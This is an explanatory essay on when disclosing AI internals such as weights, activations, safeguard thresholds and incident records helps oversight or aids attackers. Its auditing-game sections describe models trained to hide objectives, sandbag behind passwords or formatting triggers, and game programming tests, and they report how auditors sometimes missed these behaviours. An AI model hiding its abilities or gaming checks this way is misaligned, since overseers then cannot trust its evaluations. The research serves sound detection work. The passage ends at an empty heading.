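# Disclosing the internals of AI systems: when it supports oversight and when it creates new risks

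## What are the internals of an AI system, and who might be shown them?

Most people who use an AI system, or live with its decisions, see only its outputs, such as an answer, a score or a forecast. Its internals are whatever those ordinary outputs do not show, from the numbers that make up the model to the developer's file of past accidents. An overseer is anyone whose task is to check a system and have it corrected, such as a clinician, an auditor, a regulator or a participant in a public consultation. Overseers often cannot do this from outputs alone. But disclosing the internals they need can expose patients, help attackers or identify people who spoke in confidence, and this conflict varies from system to system.

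Developers can train a hospital model on the coded records of past patients to forecast what will happen to a new one. A clinician may want to know whether a forecast rests on this patient's symptoms or on something the model retained about somebody else. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given a 48-year-old patient's history of falls and almost no other detail, and predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of the futures it generated. The prediction might reflect a crude association or a real person's diagnosis. Checking which it is requires the training records, and publishing those would harm the patients in them.

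Another kind of system searches software for security flaws. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws across 680 open-source projects. The overseers here include each project's maintainers, who need to see exactly where the flaw is and what triggers it. Attackers could use the same details against anyone running the unrepaired software. Anthropic therefore tells maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before it publishes the details, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

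The last case is a platform that groups citizens by opinion. People vote on short statements about, say, a housing plan, and software sorts them into groups that tend to vote alike and summarises what each group thinks. A participant may want to check that the software has not merged a small minority into a larger group, and the obvious way is to look at the individual votes. But one person's full set of votes can be unusual enough to identify them, especially to a neighbour who already knows two or three of their opinions.

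### What there is to see

A modern AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the electronic health records (EHRs) of 228,508 patients. It has 49.5 million weights, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots. Nobody can find a fault by looking at a single weight, but an overseer with access to all of them can train the model a little further (fine-tuning) to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that ordinary questions never brought out.

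Activations are the intermediate results that a model computes, layer by layer, as it turns an input into an output. They change with every input and disappear unless someone records them. Researchers search them for patterns that accompany particular concepts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives "lying" and "honesty" as examples. Activations might therefore expose a false answer even when its text seems plausible.

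A gradient measures how quickly a chosen quantity, such as the model's error on one example, would change if someone slightly changed a weight or part of the input. Developers use gradients to train the model. An auditor can use them to adjust an input step by step towards a failure instead of guessing. For this reason, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, value gradients for finding rare failures that a standard test would miss.

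A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer, and the developer may hide it from the user. A layperson can read it, unlike the items described so far. Charnock and colleagues think it can help an evaluator distinguish a model that refuses a task, or seems to underperform, from one that lacks the ability. However, the text may not faithfully reflect the computation behind the answer.

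Much of the information an overseer needs is outside the model. Training data can show which groups of people are missing or overrepresented, and whether it included the test questions, in which case a good score means little. Hidden instructions are the text a developer places before the user's message. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question in a test, they can help explain whether it lacked the knowledge or was only instructed to decline. Safeguard thresholds are the cut-off scores at which a filter blocks a request. Together with the filter's error rates, they show whether it lets harmful requests through or blocks legitimate ones.

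Test and incident records can reveal selective reporting. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer that publishes only results obtained with the safeguards switched on, which makes the system look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. Incident records can also show that a fault came back after the developer declared it fixed.

### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues borrowed terms from software testing to describe how much access an overseer has to an AI system, and added two of their own. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents and other background information about the system. "De facto white-box" access lets an overseer run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

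| Access | What the overseer can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | Everything inside; the model and its filters appear as one lump |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal quantities, such as certain activations or the probabilities of possible next words | The complete weights and gradients |
| White-box | Inspect weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model | How the developer built, tested and deployed it |
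| Documents and staff | Read code, training data, test results and incident reports; question employees | The running model, unless another kind of access comes with it |

The bottom row can include information from deep inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists board minutes, approval emails, logs of computing use, interviews with executives and even casual conversations with employees. Interviews matter because, even if a document requires a safety sign-off for every release, only the people involved can say whether anyone ever withheld one.

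Researchers define black-, grey- and white-box access differently. In the strict sense, black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, but Charnock and colleagues also include the raw reasoning trace, which Brundage and colleagues count as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues also put training data under white-box access, while Casper and colleagues keep it separate. A statement that auditors "had black-box access" therefore leaves open whether they read the reasoning.

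*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, since it yields evidence about the actual system and lets an auditor repeat the same question a thousand times, which would be impractical with a human hiring manager. The paper also observes that stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with stronger access can find faults they would miss with weaker access, but any access that lets an auditor rebuild a system would let a thief do so too.

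Evaluators also need enough time to use this access. Charnock and colleagues note that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week.

### Four choices behind one word

"Transparency" has no settled meaning. *Information Flow* (2024), published by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), uses it for communicating what a system did, as opposed to how it reached a decision. Brundage and colleagues reserve it for disclosure to the public, and note that others use it for confidential reports to a regulator. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, ask what a decision-maker discloses, when, to whom and on what legal grounds, which is more useful than treating transparency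 as something a system either has or lacks. Leaving the law for later, a developer or regulator can decide separately what to disclose, when, to whom and in how much detail.

A company that scores job applicants by algorithm could publish its code, or it could publish only an error profile, which shows how often the system wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts people, overall and for each social group. Cofone and Strandburg would require at least an error profile for any socially important decision, and would treat lopsided errors as grounds for demanding more disclosure. They argue that error profiles raise no legitimate worry about trade secrets or about applicants gaming the system. That seems right, but error profiles can still compromise privacy. For example, an error rate for a group of three patients in a small hospital reveals a good deal about those patients.

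Anything published reaches everyone, including applicants and competitors. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests reserving demographic data for auditors and agencies. Developers can also need information from others. NTIA gives the example of a company whose image generator others have adapted, and which needs their reports of harm before it can respond.

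The risk of disclosing details depends partly on when they are disclosed. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that underpins tens of millions of web applications, were announced 18 hours before the repair was due, so that defenders would be ready to install it. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* recounts that a video released by accident let others work out how to exploit the problem, and the details leaked more than 12 hours before the repair was due. By then, governments had advised affected organisations to take their systems offline. Had the repair already been available, defenders could have installed it instead.

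Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of detail for disclosing safeguards to an evaluator. The first is a list of the measures in place and the types of incident the company tracks. The second adds thresholds and error rates. The third is direct access to the filters and to the collections of hostile prompts that developers use to train refusals. *Update Opacity* (2026), which covers AI systems that change after people have started relying on them, warns that technical notices can overwhelm experts working under time pressure, and recommends fitting the detail to the recipient's role and the urgency. A doctor on a night shift, for example, needs to know that yesterday's update changed the alerts, but does not need to see the training curves.

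### Seeing a fault and correcting it

By early November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 software flaws and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about 12 per cent. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower figure from Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 217 fixes seven months into the company's Project Glasswing. The two counts may not cover the same flaws. By either count, far more flaws have been found than fixed, because however precisely Anthropic describes a flaw, the maintainers decide what goes into their software.

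The same gap exists in the other cases. A clinician who spots a bad forecast can disregard it for one patient, but only the hospital can withdraw the model and only the developer can retrain it. A participant who finds their group missing from a summary of public opinion has no remedy unless the organisers have promised one. A patient may learn that a developer used their record, but learning this does not remove the record. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls such disclosure a necessary first step towards protecting people.

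The authority to act on a disclosure has to come from somewhere else, such as a contract, a regulator or a purchaser willing to refuse the product. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that policymakers might ban continued use of an algorithm when its user claims to know nothing about its errors, so that missing error figures would have consequences. The case for disclosure therefore depends partly on what the recipient can do about what is shown. Disclosing an unrepaired flaw to a million people adds some attackers but very few people who can repair it.

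### Three kinds of harm

Disclosure can harm the people in the data, such as the patients whose records trained the hospital model or the citizens whose votes the platform sorted. The risk depends on what is disclosed. Stibbe and colleagues attached a random label to each patient's record and tested whether their model could recover it. The model scored 0.549 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacks they tried did not reliably reveal information about individual patients, although a model they had deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients recovered almost every label. The attacks used prompts, so these results don't show that it would be safe to release the records themselves, which would expose patients far more directly.

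Disclosure can also harm people whom the system protects, even if they appear nowhere in the data and never hear of it. Examples include the users of a website built on PHP and people who could be harmed by content that a chatbot's filters are meant to block. Charnock and colleagues worry that leaked details of safeguards, including the hostile prompts used to test them, would help adversaries build better attacks.

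Developers also have a commercial interest in secrecy, because a competitor who learned how a company selects its training data could copy the method without paying for the work. Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy sometimes helps innovators recover their investment, but they find this argument weak when a government has paid for a custom-built system, since the contract has already covered the cost of inventing it.

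Developers and officials often argue both that disclosure would expose trade secrets and that it would let people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg report that New York City officials give both reasons for not telling parents how the school admissions process combines priority rules with lottery numbers. Each claim needs its own evidence. The trade secret claim holds only if a rival would exploit the secret and discourage future invention. Gaming is a serious threat only if (1) the system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure, (2) people can change the characteristics it uses, which parents cannot do with a lottery number, (3) changing them is worthwhile, and (4) the change improves people's results without making them more deserving.

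The remedies differ as well. A confidentiality agreement removes most of the commercial objection to showing an auditor the internals, because the auditor is not a competitor. A security objection may remain, because a leak from the auditor's files would still reach attackers. A company that loses sales can sue for damages or rely on a patent, but nobody can recall a working attack once it circulates. If a developer presents lost sales as a danger to the public, it makes its objection seem more serious than it is and gets secrecy when a confidentiality agreement could have been enough.

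Some internals raise both commercial and security concerns. A thief with a model's weights could sell a copy and remove its safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues mostly discuss leaks of intellectual property and security information together. This overlap is a reason to make developers state their commercial and security claims separately. The developer often knows best whether a leak would help attackers, but it also has sales to protect, so Cofone and Strandburg would not take its word for either claim.

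## When does revealing information help defenders more than attackers?

Security specialists disagreed about disclosure long before anyone considered it for AI. Many programmers hold that there is no "security through obscurity" and that a system becomes safer when outsiders can study its design and find its faults. The Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" expresses the opposite view. In a 2004 article, Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, proposed a way to tell which view is right in a given case. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the article.

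Swire considered how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to repair the weakness or alerting more of them to it. A disclosure can help each group a little or a lot, which gives four possible cases.

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain, such as a street map that everyone already has | Open source, such as the code of a program that thousands of people maintain |
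| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military, such as the position of a minefield | Information sharing, such as a list of suspects that several police forces need |

The open source and military cases are easy because one side gains much more than the other. The information sharing case is harder, and it covers much of what overseers want to see. One example is the unrepaired software flaws that Anthropic reports privately to maintainers.

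Private reporting works only if the person disclosing can tell defenders from attackers. An army can, because it knows its own officers, and it can order them to change a defence. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. The developer of a free program installed by a million strangers is in that position, since any warning that reaches all of them also reaches attackers.

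The open-source view depends on three assumptions: that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, that it improves the design of defences, and that it spreads good defences to other people. Swire thought at least one of them often fails in practice, so secrecy is useful more often than open-source advocates admit. Publishing a password, for example, helps only the attacker.

### Why secrets wear out

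*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of these ideas, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in. But one who jumps clear will step around it next time, and one who falls in can still radio friends, who can post its location online. The pit is then useless. In a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, a forum for security researchers, Swire explained that computer security often involves many attacks by people who learn from each one and tell each other what they learned.

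All of this is true of mass-market software. Someone who buys a program can attack it thousands of times at home, at almost no cost, and publish whatever works. In *Security & Obscurity*, a message to the same list, Aitel (2004) argued that attackers can run any program as often as they need. Swire replied that they may not have continuous access to software on somebody else's machine. Both situations arise with AI. A person with a copy of a model's weights can probe it without limit and without anyone noticing. If a company runs a chatbot on its own servers and monitors its use, it can count the attempts and close the account, so its secrets will last longer.

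A defender can also limit what attackers learn from repeated attacks. Swire's householder might fill in the pit every few days and dig another elsewhere, so that every attack is in effect a first attack. Or he might use hidden cameras, which intruders can walk past repeatedly without learning where they are. Similarly, a filter that openly refuses dangerous requests reveals a little about what it blocks with each refusal, while software that silently logs those requests for human review reveals much less.

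Swire used the letter L for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Adam Shostack objected in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that L is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who set it too low make bad decisions because they assume attackers will need weeks. Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate. In the PHP case, outsiders worked out the attack sooner than the defenders had planned for. Secrets in general may also be getting shorter-lived. Swire wrote in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that secrets intelligence agencies might once have kept for 25 years or more now come out well before that.

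Even if secrecy becomes less effective over time, openness can still favour attackers. In *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch modelled attackers and defenders searching the same program for errors. Attackers need to find only one error, whereas defenders have to find them all. Adding defenders brings diminishing returns: if each has a probability *p* of finding a particular error, *d* of them together have a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*.

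Suppose a program has ten errors and each searcher has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given one. A hundred defenders then have a 63 per cent chance of finding a particular error, and another hundred raise this to 87 per cent. But ten attackers have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Hiding the code makes each attacker less likely to succeed, but it leaves fewer defenders looking. Härtig and colleagues found that even an unlimited number of defenders could not be sure of winning, and their model leaves out the time needed to write and install a fix.

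### Which secrets are worth keeping

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system's security should depend on the secrecy of a key, which is a number, and never on the secrecy of its design. *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives two reasons. First, people can easily use different keys at different times and places, so a stolen key does limited damage, whereas replacing a design is slow. Second, if a computer picks the key at random, its owner can calculate how much work an attacker would need to guess it, which nobody can do for a design. A key of 128 random bits, for instance, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

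Some secrets can't be protected with a key. CITP gives the example of a troopship, whose route a navy has to hide because it can't encrypt the ship. The questions in an AI safety test are much like a key, since an evaluator can publish how it writes them, keep the current set secret and replace any that leak. A patient's diagnosis is more like the ship's route because nobody can replace it after a leak, so a hospital has to protect the record itself even if it publishes everything about the model's design.

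### What decides who gains

Swire rated how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders as either high or low. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, broke that help down into factors that people could investigate. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019, fearing that people would use the early text-generating model to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

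Publishing does less damage if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or from each other. Researchers often also argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could make it about every other. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Likewise, defenders gain nothing from a warning about a danger they already know about.

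Disclosure most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts who could almost have found it themselves. Working code helps less skilled people, since experts could write it from the paper, and trained weights help people who lack the money to train a model. A ready-made attack script takes hardly any skill to use. Knowledge meant for defenders can also help attackers, because someone who knows how a detector works can design an attack that evades it.

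How much disclosure helps defenders depends largely on whether a fix exists. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so research on how to make such a virus helps doctors much less. Nuclear research is the extreme case, because a blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help the neighbouring country build a better bunker.

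The last factor is how easily a fix spreads. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that there was no simple or completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Someone would have had to change the locks by hand in each building. A website's owner, by contrast, can fix a flaw for every visitor at once.

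### Do the lessons of software carry over to AI?

Critics of OpenAI's delay borrowed two arguments from software security, that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these arguments apply to AI, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used speech-generating software to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up, and nobody can patch it as they would software.

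Detection, a common answer to AI-generated fakes, has limits. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that after its detector filtered out the articles it could catch, the rest were harder to detect. Catching cloned voices might require monitoring phone calls, and the software would sometimes flag real people as fake. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

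Their point about social weaknesses has held up well, since people still trust a familiar voice. Their account of software now looks too hopeful because it assumed that patches were quick to write and easy to spread. Anthropic knew of fixes for only about 12 per cent of the flaws it had disclosed. Maintainers who receive reports faster than they can act on them gain less from each new one. Attackers with similar search tools may already know of the same flaws, in which case disclosure helps them less too. The contrast between software and AI has therefore narrowed, mainly because software has become harder to defend.

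Attackers' abilities have also changed, which makes secrecy less useful for old knowledge. Two master's students had already reproduced GPT-2 by the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, and anyone can now download far stronger models, so keeping GPT-2 secret would protect nobody today. Secrecy may have become more useful for new knowledge, because an AI assistant that turns a paper into working code may extend the Goldilocks zone to people who could not previously have used the paper.

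Shevlane and Dafoe were also asking about research that gives people a new ability, such as imitating a voice. But much of the evidence an overseer wants concerns a fault in one system, which the developer can try to repair. If the developer runs that system on its own servers, a single repair reaches every user at once. The doubts about whether disclosure helps defenders in AI therefore apply more strongly to publishing an attack that works on many systems than to disclosing that one hospital's model makes bad forecasts for children.

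### Weighing correction against misuse

Shevlane and Dafoe counted only the effects of disclosure on deliberate misuse. An overseer also wants to correct faults that involve no attacker, such as an inaccurate forecast or an unfair refusal. A simple formula puts both on one scale:

score = (value of correction × rise in its probability) − (cost of misuse × rise in its probability)

Suppose that showing a detail of a system to an auditor raises the probability of correction by 30 percentage points and the probability of misuse by 1 point, while publishing the detail raises them by 40 and 20 points. These increases are relative to disclosing nothing. Disclosing nothing scores zero, and a correction is worth 10.

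| Cost of misuse | Show the detail to an auditor | Publish the detail |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | (10 × 0.30) − (40 × 0.01) = 2.6 | (10 × 0.40) − (40 × 0.20) = −4 |
| 5 | (10 × 0.30) − (5 × 0.01) = 2.95 | (10 × 0.40) − (5 × 0.20) = 3 |

When misuse would do little harm, publishing the information is slightly better than showing it only to the auditor. The two options are equal when the harm from misuse is about 5.3, and above that, showing only the auditor is better. If the harm is more than 20, publishing is worse than disclosing nothing, but showing the auditor is still worthwhile.

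Publication's narrow win depends on the estimate of how much attackers learn. If defenders have underestimated this, as Shostack feared, and publication raises misuse by 22 points, its score falls to 2.9 and the auditor is the better choice. The result depends just as much on whether anyone acts on the audit. If the developer usually ignores confidential findings, so that showing the auditor raises correction by only 10 points, that option scores 0.95 when the harm from misuse is set at 5, and publication is far better.

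Nobody can measure most of these quantities directly, so the formula is useful mainly for identifying which one people disagree about. It also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. For example, a correction might help every future patient, while misuse harms the few whose records leaked. The formula leaves out a developer's lost sales. Swire later treated competitive advantage as largely separate from security, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

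### When people adapt to a published rule

Some internals are rules for making decisions about people, and people may change their behaviour once they know the rules. If a tax office publishes what triggers an audit, cheats can avoid the triggers. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) quotes the legal scholar William Stuntz, who thought it "deeply crazy" to debate police tactics in public while terrorists listen. The discussion site Reddit published its code but held back the part that protects its voting from automated accounts.

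Algorithms could make this problem worse in two ways. One algorithm may replace many human decision-makers, so a trick that works on it works everywhere it is used. It also can't detect, as an interviewer might, that every applicant has suddenly started wearing a suit.

Cofone and Strandburg reply that the conditions for gaming described earlier are seldom all met. Their example is a parole algorithm that uses data about a prisoner's past to predict the chance of rearrest. The parole board cares about violent crime, but uses rearrest as a stand-in because it has data on rearrests. Prisoners can't change the choice of stand-in, so publishing it creates no opportunity for gaming, and it lets the public object that an arrest is not the same as a violent crime. Most prisoners also can't break into official databases to falsify their records, so the main thing they can change is their own behaviour.

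Changing behaviour to avoid detection can have drawbacks. Suppose an algorithm looks for drug smugglers partly by flagging plane tickets that passengers buy with cash at the last minute. A smuggler who learns this could pay by card two weeks ahead, but would leave a trail that cash avoids. Other changes in behaviour are welcome. Someone who starts paying debts on time after learning that lenders reward it probably becomes a better borrower. Cofone and Strandburg even defend some deception, as when a job applicant changes a name to get past an algorithm that learned from biased hiring decisions.

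They also argue that complexity protects many algorithms, because an applicant would have to understand how dozens of characteristics interact and change several of them together. This is less convincing if the applicant has a copy of the formula, because software can then try thousands of combinations. This is the easy, repeated probing that Swire described. Changing the characteristics in real life would be no easier, but the applicant would have little difficulty working out which ones to change.

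Secrecy can also lead to mistakes, as Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, showed mathematically. In their model a bank approves or refuses loans, and applicants can alter their details at a cost, for instance by holding more credit cards. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant and refusal −1, so anyone facing refusal will pay up to 2 to avoid it. The bank expects this and sets a stricter rule than it otherwise would. If the rule is public, applicants know exactly how far they have to stretch. If it is secret, they guess it from the results of people they know. The "price of opacity" is the difference this makes to the bank's error rate:

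price of opacity = err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here *f* is the bank's rule, *g* is the applicants' guess at it, and err is the probability that the bank misjudges an applicant who has responded to the rule or the guess. If the price is positive, the bank makes more mistakes when it keeps its rule secret.

Even a small mistake in guessing the bank's rule can change many applicants' results. Applicants change their details just enough to pass, so they cluster at the boundary, and if they guess slightly too low, many fall just short. Hiding the rule is certain to increase the bank's error rate (a positive "price of opacity") if the share of applicants whose results change is more than twice the bank's error rate under the public rule.

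Secrecy changes the result for everyone in *E*, so it corrects the results the bank got wrong under the public rule and makes the rest wrong. The corrected results can't outnumber all the errors the bank made under the public rule, so if *E* is more than twice that number, secrecy adds more errors than it removes. For example, if a bank misjudges 5 per cent of applicants with a public rule, secrecy is certain to increase the bank's errors once it changes more than 10 per cent of results.

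Every member of *E* would get a loan under the public rule but not under the secret one. Some of them are unqualified, and the price is negative when secrecy keeps out more unqualified borrowers than qualified ones.

Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper to simulate how applicants would respond to a secret lending rule. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points even when each had 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified applicants were denied loans they would have got under a public rule. Secrecy also favours applicants who can learn more about the rule from people they know. One simulated applicant already qualified, but the bank had refused nearly everyone she knew, so she misjudged the rule, altered her details and lost the loan.

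These results assume that the bank designs its rule for fully informed applicants and then hides it. A bank that could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could adjust for them. The study also treated the site's own risk scores as the truth about who deserved a loan, and it counted wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally. Equal weighting might suit a lender, but at an airport, missing one attacker is far worse than searching a hundred harmless travellers.

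When a single missed case is this serious, an organisation may have good reason to hide something, but it rarely needs to hide the whole rule. A tax office could publish most of what it looks for and also audit some returns at random. It could keep the random selection secret and replace it every year, like a cryptographer's key.

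## Do overseers find more faults when they can look inside a model?

Casper and colleagues argued for white-box audits in 2024. At the time, as far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading commercial models could do little more than send prompts and read the replies. Researchers have since tested parts of their argument by planting faults in models and checking who finds them, and the results have given it mixed support.

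### The argument for white-box audits

Auditors can't test a model on every possible input, so their queries can reveal faults but can't rule them out. They have to guess which inputs matter, and their conclusions depend on those guesses. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues claim that each kind of internal access helps auditors find some of the faults that outside testing misses. Researchers used gradients from models with public weights to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then tried those attacks on the closed models. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. With access to training data, an auditor can trace a fault to its source, and researchers who searched widely used datasets found child-abuse material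 that others had overlooked.

Activations might provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. If the auditor also had white-box access, they could test whether any classifier can predict from the activations if a user is conservative or liberal. If none can, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

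The final step is to correct the fault. A developer who knows only that a model gives bad answers can train it on better ones, but this may hide the fault without removing it. Knowing which component is responsible could let the developer repair that component.

Casper and colleagues supported these steps with existing studies of individual techniques. Much of the evidence on gradients came from image classifiers, because gradient methods are harder to apply to text. The studies included no comparison of whole audits with and without access to the internals.

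### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers can score the result because they know the answer, whereas in an ordinary audit nobody can count the faults the auditors missed.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game in which four teams tried to discover a language model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to pursue high scores from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

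*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one successful technique used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. A person can often label a feature by looking at the text that triggers it. The game is encouraging for white-box audits, but only four teams played and three succeeded, which isn't enough to show which kind of access made the difference.

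### Models that hide what they can do

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors the harder task of detecting models that sandbag, or perform worse on a test than they could. If a model conceals that it can carry out cyberattacks, for example, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of test unless the prompt included a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools had the usual indentation. The remaining three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-reasoning.

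A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to investigate. It could prompt the models and read their activations, but couldn't train them or use gradients. It classified one of five models correctly. It was more than 90 per cent confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed.

The blue team had relied mainly on prompts and transcripts. Cedar had learned its mistakes from a real weaker model, so they looked like genuine mistakes. Yew, a harmless model, was a copy of the small model the blue team used as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. The team expected a large model to do better, so it found Yew's errors suspicious.

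The activations gave better evidence, but the team didn't trust it. The team had trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar high scores on test after test. However, they also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and they couldn't detect the sandbagging on Oak. They raised a false alarm about another harmless model, Maple, because the team had compared its scores with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. Because the team couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, it largely ignored them.

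For the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct answer from a stronger model. The team reasoned that a model that lacks an ability should learn little from one example, while a model that is hiding the ability may start to use it. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. The team also became less suspicious of Maple. But the team ran out of time to try the method on hacking challenges, and its confidence about Oak fell from 93 to 49 per cent.

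That left two of the five models classified correctly, slightly worse than chance. When Taylor and colleagues later ran the missing test, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they believe would have exposed it. The method can also cause false alarms, since it raised one harmless model's score on a difficult science test by 10 points.

One blue team and ten models, including those in a practice game, are too few to estimate how often any method works. The practice game did show that detection depends heavily on how well a model hides its sandbagging. The models in that game were simpler, and the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused none of the harmless models.

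### Comparing tools on 56 models

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They prepared 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

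With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. Each used a second model to write a variety of prompts for an unusual way of querying the target:

- continuing a piece of raw text outside the chat format (58.0 per cent);
- writing the user's next message instead of the assistant's (53.2 per cent);
- continuing a reply whose opening words the auditor had chosen (51.6 per cent).

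When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

The white-box tools read or altered activations, and their usefulness depended heavily on how the target model had been trained. The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either documents that described it or sample conversations that displayed it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

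| Training that planted the behaviour | Training to conceal it | Average success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same (34%) |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

An extra tool can make an auditor less successful by sending it after false leads. One white-box tool pushed the target model's activations towards honesty, and the target then often reported faults it didn't have. The auditing agent investigated these, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't use it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent's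 questions remained general ones about puzzles and code.

In other cases the tools did help. One target model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A black-box tool did slightly better, with 15.

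Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools, so these figures may understate what a better auditor could learn from activations. The experiment also can't measure false accusations, because every target had something to find.

### When queries are enough

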